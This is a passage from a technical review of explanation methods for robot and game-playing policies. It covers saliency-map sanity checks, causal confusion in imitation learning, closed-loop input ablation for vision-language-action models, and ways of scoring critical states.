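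Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which combines the network's feature maps. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the test because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the image itself.

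In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a digit's shape had no relationship to its label, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, and a person could easily have taken the map for an explanation. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. If the co-worker sees a map that clearly outlines the cracked part, the outline may come from the photograph and not from the policy.

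In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the same test to policies for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. They compared five methods that edit the image, including SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. Most of the maps changed substantially as the layers became random. The blur maps changed little when only the output layer was random, which is worrying because that layer turns the network's features into a choice of action.

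The maps depended little on the output layer because of the formula for the blur score, which adds up the changes in the scores of all actions. A blur that disturbs the features in the last hidden layer will disturb almost any set of scores computed from them, including random ones, so the total can look much the same. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, so the blur itself was not the cause. These results support Puri and colleagues' earlier criticism of the formula.

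Huber and colleagues use this test only to find methods that do not work at all. They measured accuracy separately, using a program that replaces every pixel in an image and then restores the original pixels 84 at a time (about 1.2% of the image), starting with those the map ranks highest. After each step, the program records the advantage of the policy's original action, which is how much the action's value exceeds the overall value of the state. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, the advantage rises early and the area under the advantage curve is large. The table gives the average area for SARFA maps and for maps with random scores.

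| Game | SARFA, hidden pixels black | Random map, hidden pixels black | SARFA, hidden pixels noise | Random map, hidden pixels noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA beat the random maps in all four games when the hidden pixels were black and lost to them in all four when the hidden pixels were noise. Huber and colleagues had made these SARFA maps by blacking out small areas. When they made the maps with blur instead, the result for Pac-Man rose to 1.12 with noise and fell to 0.23 with black. The results varied widely between states, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little, but the overall pattern supports the paper's conclusion that each map shows how sensitive a policy is to one kind of edit. This would also matter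 on the conveyor belt, because the network may treat a black patch over a crack as a bigger crack.

### Attention maps of robot policies in 2026

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) write in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that studies typically make saliency maps of a few isolated frames from one trained policy, and that a person then interprets the policy's strategy from the maps.

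In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with the help of a second network that had learned from successful and failed attempts. They show where the action tokens attend in the camera image, colouring only the 3% to 10% of it that receives the most attention. The coloured patches lie on grippers, handles and other objects that the robot needs. In two-arm tasks, such as lifting a pot or picking up bottles, the patches cover both arms and the objects, and the paper describes this as "confirming robust task-level coordination". It also says the low attention on backgrounds demonstrates "strong immunity to visual distractor noise".

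None of the paper's other evidence tests these readings of the maps. Liu and colleagues report success rates, retrain the policy without some of the training stages, and check whether the second network's predictions separate successes from failures. They do not mask or move a highlighted region to see whether the policy depends on it.

The success rates show how little the attention maps add. The policy lifted the pot in 99% of attempts in ordinary scenes and 100% in scenes with randomised lighting, backgrounds and clutter, but the four policies it was compared with also managed 99% or 100%. It picked up the bottles in only 69% and 66% of attempts. This was better than the other four, but it still failed about a third of the time at a task for which the map supposedly confirms robust coordination.

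Stronger evidence on distractors comes from changing the scene. Across twelve tasks, the policy succeeded in 85.7% of attempts in ordinary scenes and 86.1% in randomised ones. The policy without the new training was equally robust, at 80.1% and 80.2%. So the robustness is probably real and can be seen without an attention map, but the new training does not seem to have produced it.

Attention can also look better in a policy that performs worse. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, π0.5's strongest attention fell on the robot or a relevant object 63% of the time, far less often than OpenVLA's. Yet on the same ten household tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 93.5% of attempts and OpenVLA in 58%. Well-placed attention is therefore a poor sign of competence, though this comparison doesn't show that it does harm, because the two models differ in many other ways.

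*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) gives further evidence that heat maps of attention to image patches leave out part of the route from the image to the action. In the deeper layers of the robot models it examined, the tokens for the written instruction also contain the target's location, and the part of the model that generates movements reads it from those tokens through only one to three layers. The experiments covered only the start of each task, before the robot moved, so the models may work differently during a grasp.

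### Using maps to find hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for exploration, meaning that a map can suggest a claim for an experiment to test. Of the three claims in their survey that had further evidence, two show how this can work, both from a paper by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man policy might be memorising positions. They placed an extra pellet beside a path that the policy had followed in training, and the policy went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, their policy tended to shoot from the left, which helped it clear a triangular formation of ships. When they turned the triangle upside down, the policy kept shooting from the left and failed.

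In these cases a map led to an experiment that revealed a weakness a high score would have hidden. The hint-pixel test of Greydanus and colleagues also supports using the maps. However, three tested claims out of 46 are far too few to estimate how often a hypothesis from a map is right.

Beylier and colleagues try to make the exploration more systematic. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, average the total over a fixed set of inputs, and track it throughout training. Since the inputs never change, any change in an object's total must come from the network's weights, whereas an edge detector would give the same result every time. They also repeat their main analyses with several saliency methods and compare policies that differ in one respect, such as the reward.

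In a simulation of human movement, this showed that policies relied too heavily on a redundant sensory channel. The researchers accept that these totals cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, so they also test the policy's behaviour, for example by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout. Like object maps, the approach is limited because someone must list the objects in advance.

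Saliency maps are also more useful for raising suspicions than for ruling them out. A bright label beside the crack is a reason for the co-worker to have an engineer cover the label and run the belt again, and researchers have begun to run such tests on whole manipulation tasks. A dark label should not reassure her, because the arm may still respond to it in other frames, or in combination with something else when no single edit removes both.

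## Which inputs decide whether the robot completes its task?

Covering a part's label in a stored image shows the engineer only how the arm's next command changes. Covering the label on the real part and running the belt again also shows whether the arm still lifts the part. During that run, the changed command can affect every later image and command, so an input can change one command a great deal without affecting the outcome, or change it very little and still make the task fail.

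Suppose the arm is reaching for a part, and something briefly hides the part's edge from the camera. If the gripper is still 30 cm away, the command might shift by 3 cm, but the arm corrects its path once the edge is visible again. If the gripper is about to close, a shift of 5 mm might knock the part off the belt. A saliency score based on the squared change in the command would be 36 times as high in the earlier frame, although only the later error could ruin the task.

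Single-frame tests can isolate the effect of one input. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) records one successful run, then recomputes the action at each recorded state under different instructions, keeping the images, the arm's position and the random noise the same. Any difference in the action must therefore come from the instruction. But the robot never carries out the new actions, so the test can't show what they would have led to.

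A strong response to an input doesn't mean the input helps, either. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) studied a system in which a planner passes target positions to a network that generates the movements. One modification made the movements respond about 3.5 times as strongly to the targets as to a fresh draw of random noise, but their response to the camera fell sharply and the success rate dropped to 15%. With another modification, the movements responded only 0.43 times as strongly to the targets as to the noise. That version succeeded in 96.2% of attempts, and it did use the targets, since erasing them lowered its success rate by 7.4 percentage points.

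### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy can predict an expert's actions almost perfectly while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always go together, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so a network that relies on it does not start braking, while a network whose images leave out the dashboard drives well.

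This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Testing the policy on recordings held back from training will not reveal the problem, because the light and the braking also occur together in those recordings.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by displaying the previous action as a number on the screen of several video games. All their policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower error than the one that did not, but it scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which adding the car's past positions lowered perplexity on recordings from 0.989 to 0.834, which means better predictions. But with this added input, the car drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

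As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and looked for the one that earned the most reward. This took tens of runs on simple control tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had themselves added the misleading cue to simplified environments. It concentrates on a common case that arises naturally, in which a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) finds misleading inputs by varying a run's starting state, which requires neither rewards nor further questions to the expert.

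A saliency map of a single frame could reveal that the policy relies on the brake light, since hiding the light would remove the braking command. But someone still has to recognise that the highlighted region is an effect of the action, which is harder with a robot arm. A map that highlights half-closed fingers in the wrist camera's image looks sensible, even if the policy is closing the gripper only because the gripper is already closing.

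### Random blurring and the Interventional Significance Score

The Interventional Significance Score, from *Embodied Interpretability*, measures how much a policy's next action changes when random parts of the image are blurred. For each of *N* masks, a program divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, leaves each cell sharp with probability *p*, and blurs the others. The policy then computes an action *a*ₖ for the *k*th masked image, which the program compares with the action *a*\* for the original. The score of region *i* is

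*S*ᵢ = 1/(*N*(1 − *p*)) · Σₖ (1 − *m*ᵢₖ)‖*a*ₖ − *a*\*‖²

where *m*ᵢₖ is 1 if mask *k* leaves the region sharp and 0 if it blurs it. The score estimates the average squared change in the action when region *i* is blurred, whatever happens to the other regions. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that the random choice of masks doesn't push it up or down on average. That says nothing about whether blurring is a good way to remove information.

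A region with no influence can still score above zero, so the scores are best read as a ranking. In the earlier example of two lane markings, if the masks hide each region half the time, independently of the others, each marking would score 0.5 (twice the earlier figure, because this formula has no factor of ½). A patch of sky would score 0.25, because a quarter of the masks that hide the sky also hide both markings.

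The paper defines influence by how much the whole probability distribution over actions changes, but the program measures only the squared change in the action. The two are proportional if the actions follow a Gaussian distribution with the same fixed spread σ in every direction. In that case, with μ and μ′ as the average actions before and after masking, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

*D*_KL = ‖μ − μ′‖² / 2σ²

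The squared change can mislead when a policy has several good options. Suppose an arm passes a box on the left or the right with equal probability, so its average direction is straight ahead. If blurring the box makes the arm drive straight into it, the average stays the same and the formula gives zero, although the behaviour has changed completely. The paper therefore limits the proxy to policies with one dominant way of doing the task. Even then, the score measures only influence on the next action, and the method deliberately leaves out the later effects that decide whether the task succeeds.

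### Does reliance on the background predict failure?

*Embodied Interpretability* introduces the Nuisance Mass Ratio to connect the maps with task success. A simulator labels each pixel as part of the robot, an object or support the task needs, or a nuisance, such as a wall, a reflection or an unrelated object. The ratio is the share of the highest-scoring pixels, usually the top 10%, that fall on nuisances.

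The experiment used the VLA π0.5, fine-tuned on 18 simulated tasks and tested on those and 23 new ones. Each task had 25 trials for each of five random seeds. Average success was 59% on the training tasks, 29% on new tasks with similar objects or movements, and 17% on the least familiar ones. Across all the tasks, a higher ratio went with a lower success rate (correlation −0.77), which corresponds to about 59% of the variation in success. This highlighted correlation was the strongest from the five cut-offs tested.

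This result is promising for spotting tasks on which a policy may fail, but it is weaker evidence that the ratio predicts generalisation, because the experiment compares tasks for a single fine-tuned policy. On unfamiliar tasks, the policy may fail more often and produce messier maps without the background causing the failures. Tasks also differ in how much of the image the background fills, which would affect the ratio even if the scores were random. A factory choosing between two policies cannot tell from this experiment whether the one with the lower ratio will cope better with new parts. Because the robot's own gripper counts as relevant, a policy that merely continues its previous movement could also have a low ratio.

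The paper tested faithfulness by adding texture, warping the image or covering patches in the backgrounds of 1,000 episodes, then checking whether the maps changed most when the actions did. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the Interventional Significance Score, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, and 0.33 to 0.47 for a measure based on the size of the image encoder's outputs. The test favors the new score because its maps are computed from changes in the action. The attention weights also came from the image encoder, before the network combines the image with the instruction, so they are a poor substitute for the attention of the part that generates movements.

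Experiments on real robots give better evidence that this kind of masking finds useful regions. In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid parts of the camera images and measured how much worse π0.5 became at predicting the demonstrated action. They trained a small network to predict these scores, then retrained the policy so that its attention followed them. The average success rate on four precise tasks, including inserting a straw and plugging in a connector, rose from 77.0% to 91.5%. The full method is not post-hoc because it retrains the policy, but the masking scores come from an already trained policy. The gain suggests that these scores contain information that matters on hardware, even though the masking uses one frame at a time.

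### Repeating the task without one of the inputs

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, directly measure how inputs affect task success. They start from one successful run of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the VLA OpenVLA, on a task from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. A program splits the run into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements change markedly. Each boundary falls where the policy receives new input, which happens every eight actions.

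Each phase has four inputs: an outside camera, a wrist camera, readings of the robot's own position, and the instruction. Kim and Park treat each combination of phase and input as a block, such as "wrist camera during the approach". To remove a block, they replace the camera image or position readings with their average, or the instruction with an empty string. They then run the task again from the same starting state. The simulator supplies new observations after each movement, so the policy can recover from an early mistake, or the mistake can lead to a failed grasp.

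They give each block a Shapley value, which is its average contribution to success over different orders of restoring the blocks. If two camera views are each enough to complete a task, removing one at a time fails to identify either as important, as with the two lane markings. But when a program restores them one by one, the first raises success from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each view averages ½ over the two orders.

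In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. In the tasks that test spatial descriptions, the wrist camera mattered most early, and the position readings became more important later. In the tasks that vary the goal, the instruction mattered early, followed by the wrist camera and the position readings. A single importance score for the wrist camera would hide this pattern.

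Kim and Park then removed the one to five highest-ranked blocks, or kept only those, and ran the tasks again. The table summarises the results, and higher scores are better. "Removing" measures how much success the policy lost, and "keeping" measures how much it regained compared with having no normal input.

| How the blocks were ranked | Removing the top blocks | Keeping only the top blocks |
|---|---|---|
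| Shapley values from whole runs | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time, whole runs | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Shapley values did better than the immediate change in the action on both measures, which supports using closed-loop tests. However, Kim and Park found no clear difference between Shapley values and the simpler method of removing one block at a time in how much success the policy lost. The simpler method also uses whole runs but needs far fewer. An engineer who only wants to know which missing input would break the task may not need Shapley values. The low scores for keeping a few blocks show that the policy rarely completes a task with so few inputs.

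The experiments also confirm that a robot can complete its task even after its movement is disturbed. In pairs of blocks that partly substituted for each other, losing the earlier one often made the later one more valuable. In 62.5% of such cases, the later input helped the robot complete the task without bringing the gripper back towards its original path. Kim and Park report that losing an earlier input made later ones 3.3 times as valuable, raising their average contribution from 2.5 to 8.2 percentage points. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the starting contribution was small and they selected the pairs because an initial test had already shown this kind of relationship.

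### Policies that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

The instruction can look unimportant because the task is already clear from the scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on LIBERO with and without the instruction.

| Model | Success with instruction | Success without instruction | Without instruction, only the goal varies |
|---|---|---|---|
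| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

The tasks in the last column share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Success falls sharply there, which fits Kim and Park's finding that the instruction matters early in the same group of tasks. Elsewhere, a policy can often complete the task by recognising the scene and repeating what it did there in training. A success rate of 97% is therefore little evidence that the robot follows instructions.

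Fang and colleagues tested this by giving the robot new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% of attempts and the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. A policy that carries out the old task instead is clearly not following the instruction, though some of the other failures could reflect a lack of skill. When the researchers removed the training task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so the old object had evidently been drawing the robots away from the new one.

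The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, but only one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The gripper touched the left cup in only 2 of 10 trials when asked for it, and the right cup in only 3 of 10. Because the cups were identical, a lack of grasping skill is unlikely to explain the failures.

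Instructions may also lose influence as a movement progresses. *DeRail* (2026) changed the instruction partway through simulated tasks, after discarding any movements the policy had already planned. π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of attempts when the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34.4% when it came after 25. The robot's awkward position by then may explain some of the decline. But even after further training on the instruction "remain still", policies often kept reaching for an object when the gripper was already close to it, so a written command is not a reliable way for a co-worker to stop such an arm.

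Both papers raised success rates without retraining the VLA itself. They compared its action under the instruction with its action under no instruction or a competing one, then amplified the difference. π0.5's success rose from 13.2% to 21.7% on Fang and colleagues' new instructions with one version of this method, and from 5.8% to 54.6% in one of *DeRail*'s tests. So in many of these cases the instruction was affecting the policy's output, but too weakly to change what the robot did.

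### Strange images, long tests and real hardware

A policy can fail when an input is replaced because it needed the missing information or because it had never seen anything like the replacement. *DeRail* found that success fell almost to zero when a constant average image replaced the camera's view, but this experiment cannot distinguish between the two causes. Tests with empty instructions have the same problem. When given new instructions, π0 completed the instructed task in only 9.6% of attempts and the old one in 45.0%. It also lost far more success than the other models when it had no instruction, so that loss does not show that it follows instructions closely.

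Kim and Park repeated their analysis with grey, blurred and noisy replacement images and got similar rankings of the blocks, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. The results are therefore less likely to depend on the choice of replacement, but all the replacement images are unnatural. Fang and colleagues removed an object from the scene instead, which produces an ordinary picture. Atrey and colleagues similarly changed the state of a game rather than its pixels. Studying the network's internal activations also avoids altered images, but activations can contain information that doesn't affect the action.

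Time is another obstacle. One map of the Interventional Significance Score takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so the method suits analysis after a run. Closed-loop tests take much longer. A task with five phases has 20 blocks, and Kim and Park's 128 random orders require 2,688 runs for each kind of replacement. At a minute per run, a real robot would need about 45 hours for those runs, not counting the time to put everything back in place. Removing one block at a time, with ten trials for each of the 20 blocks and ten with the normal inputs, would take 210 runs, or three and a half hours.

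A simulator can restore the same starting state each time, and it labels the background without error. On a factory floor, the light changes, parts slip, and a separate program has to find the background in the image, so its mistakes affect the Nuisance Mass Ratio. Kim and Park tested only one policy in simulation, with one successful run per task as the reference. An input that decides success in simulation may matter more or less on the real belt. Engineers can check a few important inputs on the real arm, but ten trials per condition will reveal only large differences. For example, the difference between eight successes with the label visible and six with it covered could easily be chance.

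## Which states are critical, and how are they found?

Researchers measure how critical a state is by comparing the robot's action there with alternatives. Their definitions differ mainly in which alternatives they include. Some include every available action, even ones the robot would never take. Others include only small errors, such as closing the gripper 5 mm to one side, or only the actions the policy might choose. The same day of robot work can therefore yield quite different sets of critical states, depending on the definition.

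### The cost of a different action

Huang and colleagues give two definitions. In the first, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold *t* that the engineers choose:

*H*(π(·|*s*)) < *t*

In the second, a state is critical if the best action value exceeds the average by more than a threshold:

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − (1/|*A*|) Σ *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

Here |*A*| is the number of available actions, so the left-hand side is the expected loss from picking an action at random instead of the best one.

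Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions instead.

As before, the inspection arm can lift a part, wait, or push the part into the scrap chute. In one state, a cracked part is about to leave the arm's reach, and only lifting will catch it. In another, a cracked part has just arrived and the chute is full. The arm can lift the part now or a moment later, but pushing it would jam the chute. The entropies in the table assume a softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*), with the temperature *T* set to 1. They are in nats, which use the natural logarithm (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

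| State | Values (lift, wait, push) | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part about to leave | 10, 0, 0 | 6.67 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Part just arrived, chute full | 10, 10, −5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0.69 |

Best minus worst ranks the full chute as more critical, while the other three measures rank the departing part higher. Both rankings are reasonable, because the arm has to take one particular action when the part is about to leave and avoid one particular mistake when the chute is full. That mistake is worse than anything the arm could do in the other state. A co-worker who worries about jams would want to see the full chute, but three of the four measures would rank it second.

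The results also depend on the list of actions. Amir and Amir warn that the gap in value between the best and worst actions may make little sense as a measure when there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. A robot arm can swing into the belt at full speed from almost any position, so this gap could be large in nearly every state.

A state can be critical without being difficult. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the best-minus-worst measure to a small version of Pac-Man. The highest scores went to states where the player was right next to food, because eating it is worth much more than moving away. A player hardly needs guidance in those states.

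### What entropy says about training

Low entropy can only identify critical states if the policy acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no reason to do so. If two actions are almost equally good, the policy can settle on the slightly better one every time, and its entropy will be close to zero in every state. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step:

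*R* + α*H*(π(·|*s*))

A policy trained this way spreads its probability over several actions in states where doing so reduces reward only slightly, and concentrates it in states where a wrong action would reduce reward a lot.

The weight α affects which states look critical. In the ideal case, the trained policy is a softmax of its action values (with the entropy bonus included), and α is the temperature. If the temperature in the example were 10 instead of 1, the entropies would be 0.98 for the departing part and 0.95 for the full chute, which would reverse the ranking even though the action values are the same.

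Huang and colleagues found entropy less reliable than action values partly because of action clipping, in which the simulator cuts off commands beyond a limit. For example, if the simulator reduces every steering command above 1 to 1, a policy can spread its commands between 1 and 5. Its entropy is high, so it receives the entropy bonus, but the car turns the wheel as far as it will go every time. Spreading out the commands doesn't affect the action values, since all those commands lead to the same result.

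In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use entropy in the opposite way, treating *high* entropy as a sign that a state is critical. Their policies are language models that answer questions by searching for and reading web pages. They define a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the action in that state is sampled repeatedly and the policy then takes its most likely actions to the end. In more than half of 294 states from 70 tasks, resampling the action made almost no difference to the outcome. The standard deviation exceeded 0.4 in about 10% of the states.

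Redrawing actions takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues use entropy as a substitute. Highly critical states had higher entropy than the others (*p* = 0.002), with an effect size, Cliff's delta, of 0.42. If there are no ties, this means that a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71% of the time. Entropy is good enough for deciding where to focus training, which is the method's purpose. Choosing branching points by entropy instead of at random raised the average answer score from 56.2 to 58.4. But entropy would be a rather unreliable way to choose ten states to show a supervisor.

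The two approaches disagree partly because they consider different alternative actions. If a car's policy always brakes at a red light, redrawing its action changes nothing, so the state has zero criticality for Shen and colleagues, however bad it would be not to brake. Their definition finds decisions where the policy's action still varies, which are the ones further training can improve. A supervisor also needs to see the decisions that never vary, especially if some are wrong.

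Even on their own definition, high entropy can be misleading, because entropy alone doesn't show whether the choice between actions affects the outcome. In the belt example, the softmax policy's entropy with the full chute is 0.69, but redrawing its action gives a standard deviation of only 0.006, because it nearly always picks one of two equally good actions. A poorly trained arm that is equally likely to lift or wait when the part is about to leave would also have an entropy of 0.69, but its standard deviation would be 5.

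Low entropy indicates a critical state only if training rewarded randomness wherever it was harmless. Using high entropy as the indicator assumes instead that the policy is confident when a decision is easy or unimportant and uncertain when plausible options lead to different results. Training can also change entropy in all states at once. Shen and colleagues report that entropy quickly collapsed under GRPO, a common method for training language models, but kept rising under their own method. A fixed threshold would therefore select different states depending on the training method and when training stopped.

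A cloned policy satisfies neither assumption very well, because its entropy largely reflects how much the demonstrations varied. If two operators pass a box on different sides, the policy may have high entropy near the box even though both routes are safe. If every operator happened to make an unimportant movement the same way, the policy will have low entropy during that movement.

### From 10,000 time steps to ten pictures

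To select states for people to look at, Huang and colleagues trained policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated motorway. Steering is continuous, so they divided its range into 200 evenly spaced commands and computed best minus average over those. The selection then took four steps:

1. Run the policy for 10,000 time steps and score every state.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest scores, which leaves 1,000 states.
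3. Sort these into ten clusters of similar states, using the output of the policy network's last hidden layer to measure similarity.
4. Show what the policy does in the most critical state of each cluster.

The clustering avoids repetition, since the ten highest-scoring states might all come from the same overtaking manoeuvre. It groups states that the network represents similarly, so two scenes that look different to a passenger can end up in the same cluster, and she then sees only one of them.

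The pipeline always returns ten states, even when the policy encounters nothing very dangerous, because "the top 10%" is a relative standard. It also doesn't show how often each situation occurs, and it can select only states that occurred in the recorded runs. The better of the two driving policies crashed about once every 700 time steps, so 10,000 steps would contain around 14 crashes. A situation that arises once in 100,000 steps would probably not appear.

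A state's absence from the critical set is hard to interpret. A car's critical states may include no red light because the recording contained none, or because the red lights shared a cluster with a pedestrian crossing that scored slightly higher. An engineer can check by putting the car in front of a red light in the simulator and computing that state's score.

### Putting critical states into clips

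A single picture may not show what the robot is doing. Amir and Amir note that watching a self-driving car for one second reveals little, so they place each critical state in a short clip. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, builds a summary while the agent runs. In their experiments, the agent played 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man, and the summary could hold five clips of 40 states each.

At every step, the program computes the best-minus-worst score for the current state. If the summary has space, the program adds the state. If the summary is full, it adds the state only when the new score is higher than the lowest one in the summary, and drops the lowest-scoring clip. It then waits ten more steps and saves a clip of the 29 states before the critical one, the critical state itself and the ten after it. The number of states after the critical one matters because a clip that ends too early may show the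 agent's decision but not the consequence.

To prevent overlapping clips, the program ignores the 50 states after each one it adds, so it can miss a more critical state that soon follows a less critical one. If the arm handles a slightly awkward part and drops the next part 30 steps later, the clip of the awkward part will end before the drop, and the program will not consider the drop for its own clip. Repeated runs reduce this problem, since the same kind of failure may occur again when the program is not ignoring states.

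The basic algorithm can also fill all five clips with near-identical scenes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that clip only if the new state scores higher. A moderately critical state can therefore stay in the summary unless a similar one scores higher. The comparison needs a measure of distance between states, which is simple for a short list of game features but harder for camera images. The best-minus-worst score and the diversity variant are still used, for example as the baseline in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

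Amir and Amir acknowledge that viewers may give too much weight to events in the clips, and suggest that summaries should convey how likely each situation is. Otherwise, a co-worker who sees five near-accidents in a row could conclude that the arm has them constantly.

### When the critic and the policy disagree

Huang and colleagues trained their policies with an actor-critic method, which produces two networks. The actor is the policy and can drive the car without the critic, which estimates the action values. Critical states chosen from action values therefore depend on the critic's estimates, which may not match the policy's behaviour. For instance, the critic might assign a higher value to waiting than to lifting in a state where the arm always lifts. Engineers can check for this by comparing the policy's action with the critic's highest-valued action in every selected state. Some policies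 always take the action with the highest estimated value, so this mismatch cannot occur, but the estimates can still be wrong.

Value estimates are likely to be worst for actions that the robot has rarely tried. This particularly affects the best-minus-worst score, which depends on the value of an action that a good policy avoids. Training with an entropy bonus helps somewhat, because the policy tries a wider range of actions and the critic learns from the results. Amir and Amir also note that a poor agent may give low scores to states that people consider important, since the scores come from its own action values. They suggest combining scores from several agents.

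A poor critic is a serious problem for a supervisor. If the arm has never learned that jamming the chute is harmful, its critic may give pushing almost the same value as lifting. The full chute then won't appear among the critical states. The co-worker can notice the omission only if she already knows a full chute is dangerous.

### Small errors by imitation policies

Best minus average and best minus worst both include actions that a competent robot would never take. Someone supervising a cloned policy is usually more worried about small inaccuracies, such as a gripper that closes slightly off centre. Ciftci and colleagues base their State Criticality Measure, SCRIM, on these. For a state from a demonstration, they define criticality as

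*C*(*s*) = max *Q̄*(*s*, *a*ᴱ + δ) − *Q̄*(*s*, *a*ᴱ)

where *a*ᴱ is the expert's action, and the maximum covers every disturbance δ within a small limit on each component of the action. A successful run has a reward of −1 and a failed one 0, so a higher *Q̄* means that failure is more likely. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, if the worst small disturbance lowers the chance of success from 90% to 30%, the state's score is 0.6.

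The program cannot try every disturbance, so it trains a network, the adversary, to find harmful ones while a critic learns *Q̄*. The resulting score differs from the definition in two ways. First, the adversary learns to disturb the cloned policy's actions, but the score applies its disturbance to the expert's actions. Second, the critic learns from runs in which the adversary keeps disturbing the actions, so a high score does not strictly mean that one small error followed by normal behaviour would ruin the task.

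The size of the limit on disturbances also matters, because no state seems critical if the limit is too small and every state does if it is too large. In a simulated cube-stacking task with actions scaled from −1 to 1, random disturbances of up to 0.005 at every step cut the success rate from 72% to 24%, and disturbances of up to 0.02 cut it to zero. Ciftci and colleagues used a limit of 0.005 for this task and allowed shifts of up to 7 mm on a real arm.

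When a simulated robot picks up a hammer, SCRIM peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. A small misalignment at this uneventful moment can make the hammer fall later. Huang's best-minus-average measure peaks during contact instead.

Ciftci and colleagues also used the scores to retrain cloned policies with more weight on critical states. Across four simulated tasks, average success was 48.5% with equal weights, 61.5% with SCRIM and 46.0% with best minus average. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, SCRIM weights raised success from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape on a hook, with 25 trials each. The adversary needed only 50 and 150 practice runs on the robot for these two tasks. The gains suggest that the scores identify moments where accuracy matters, although peg insertion did no better than with equal weights.

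The comparison is somewhat unfair to best minus average. Huang's critic learned alongside a policy that deliberately tried varied actions. The critic in this comparison learned from runs of the frozen cloned policy, which for the hammer task always takes the same action in a given state, so its values for other actions must have been mostly extrapolation. The results show that the measure works poorly for a cloned policy with such a critic, but they are weaker evidence about Huang's original method.

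### Changing the action at critical steps

The most direct way to test a selection is to interfere with the robot at the selected steps and see whether it does worse. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to find critical states. It leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to keep the policy's action or replace it with a random one. The mask should randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the total reward close to the original. A state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the policy's action there. The method requires only the ability to run the policy and override its actions, not a critic. Over ten games, the masked policy's reward differed from the original by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most.

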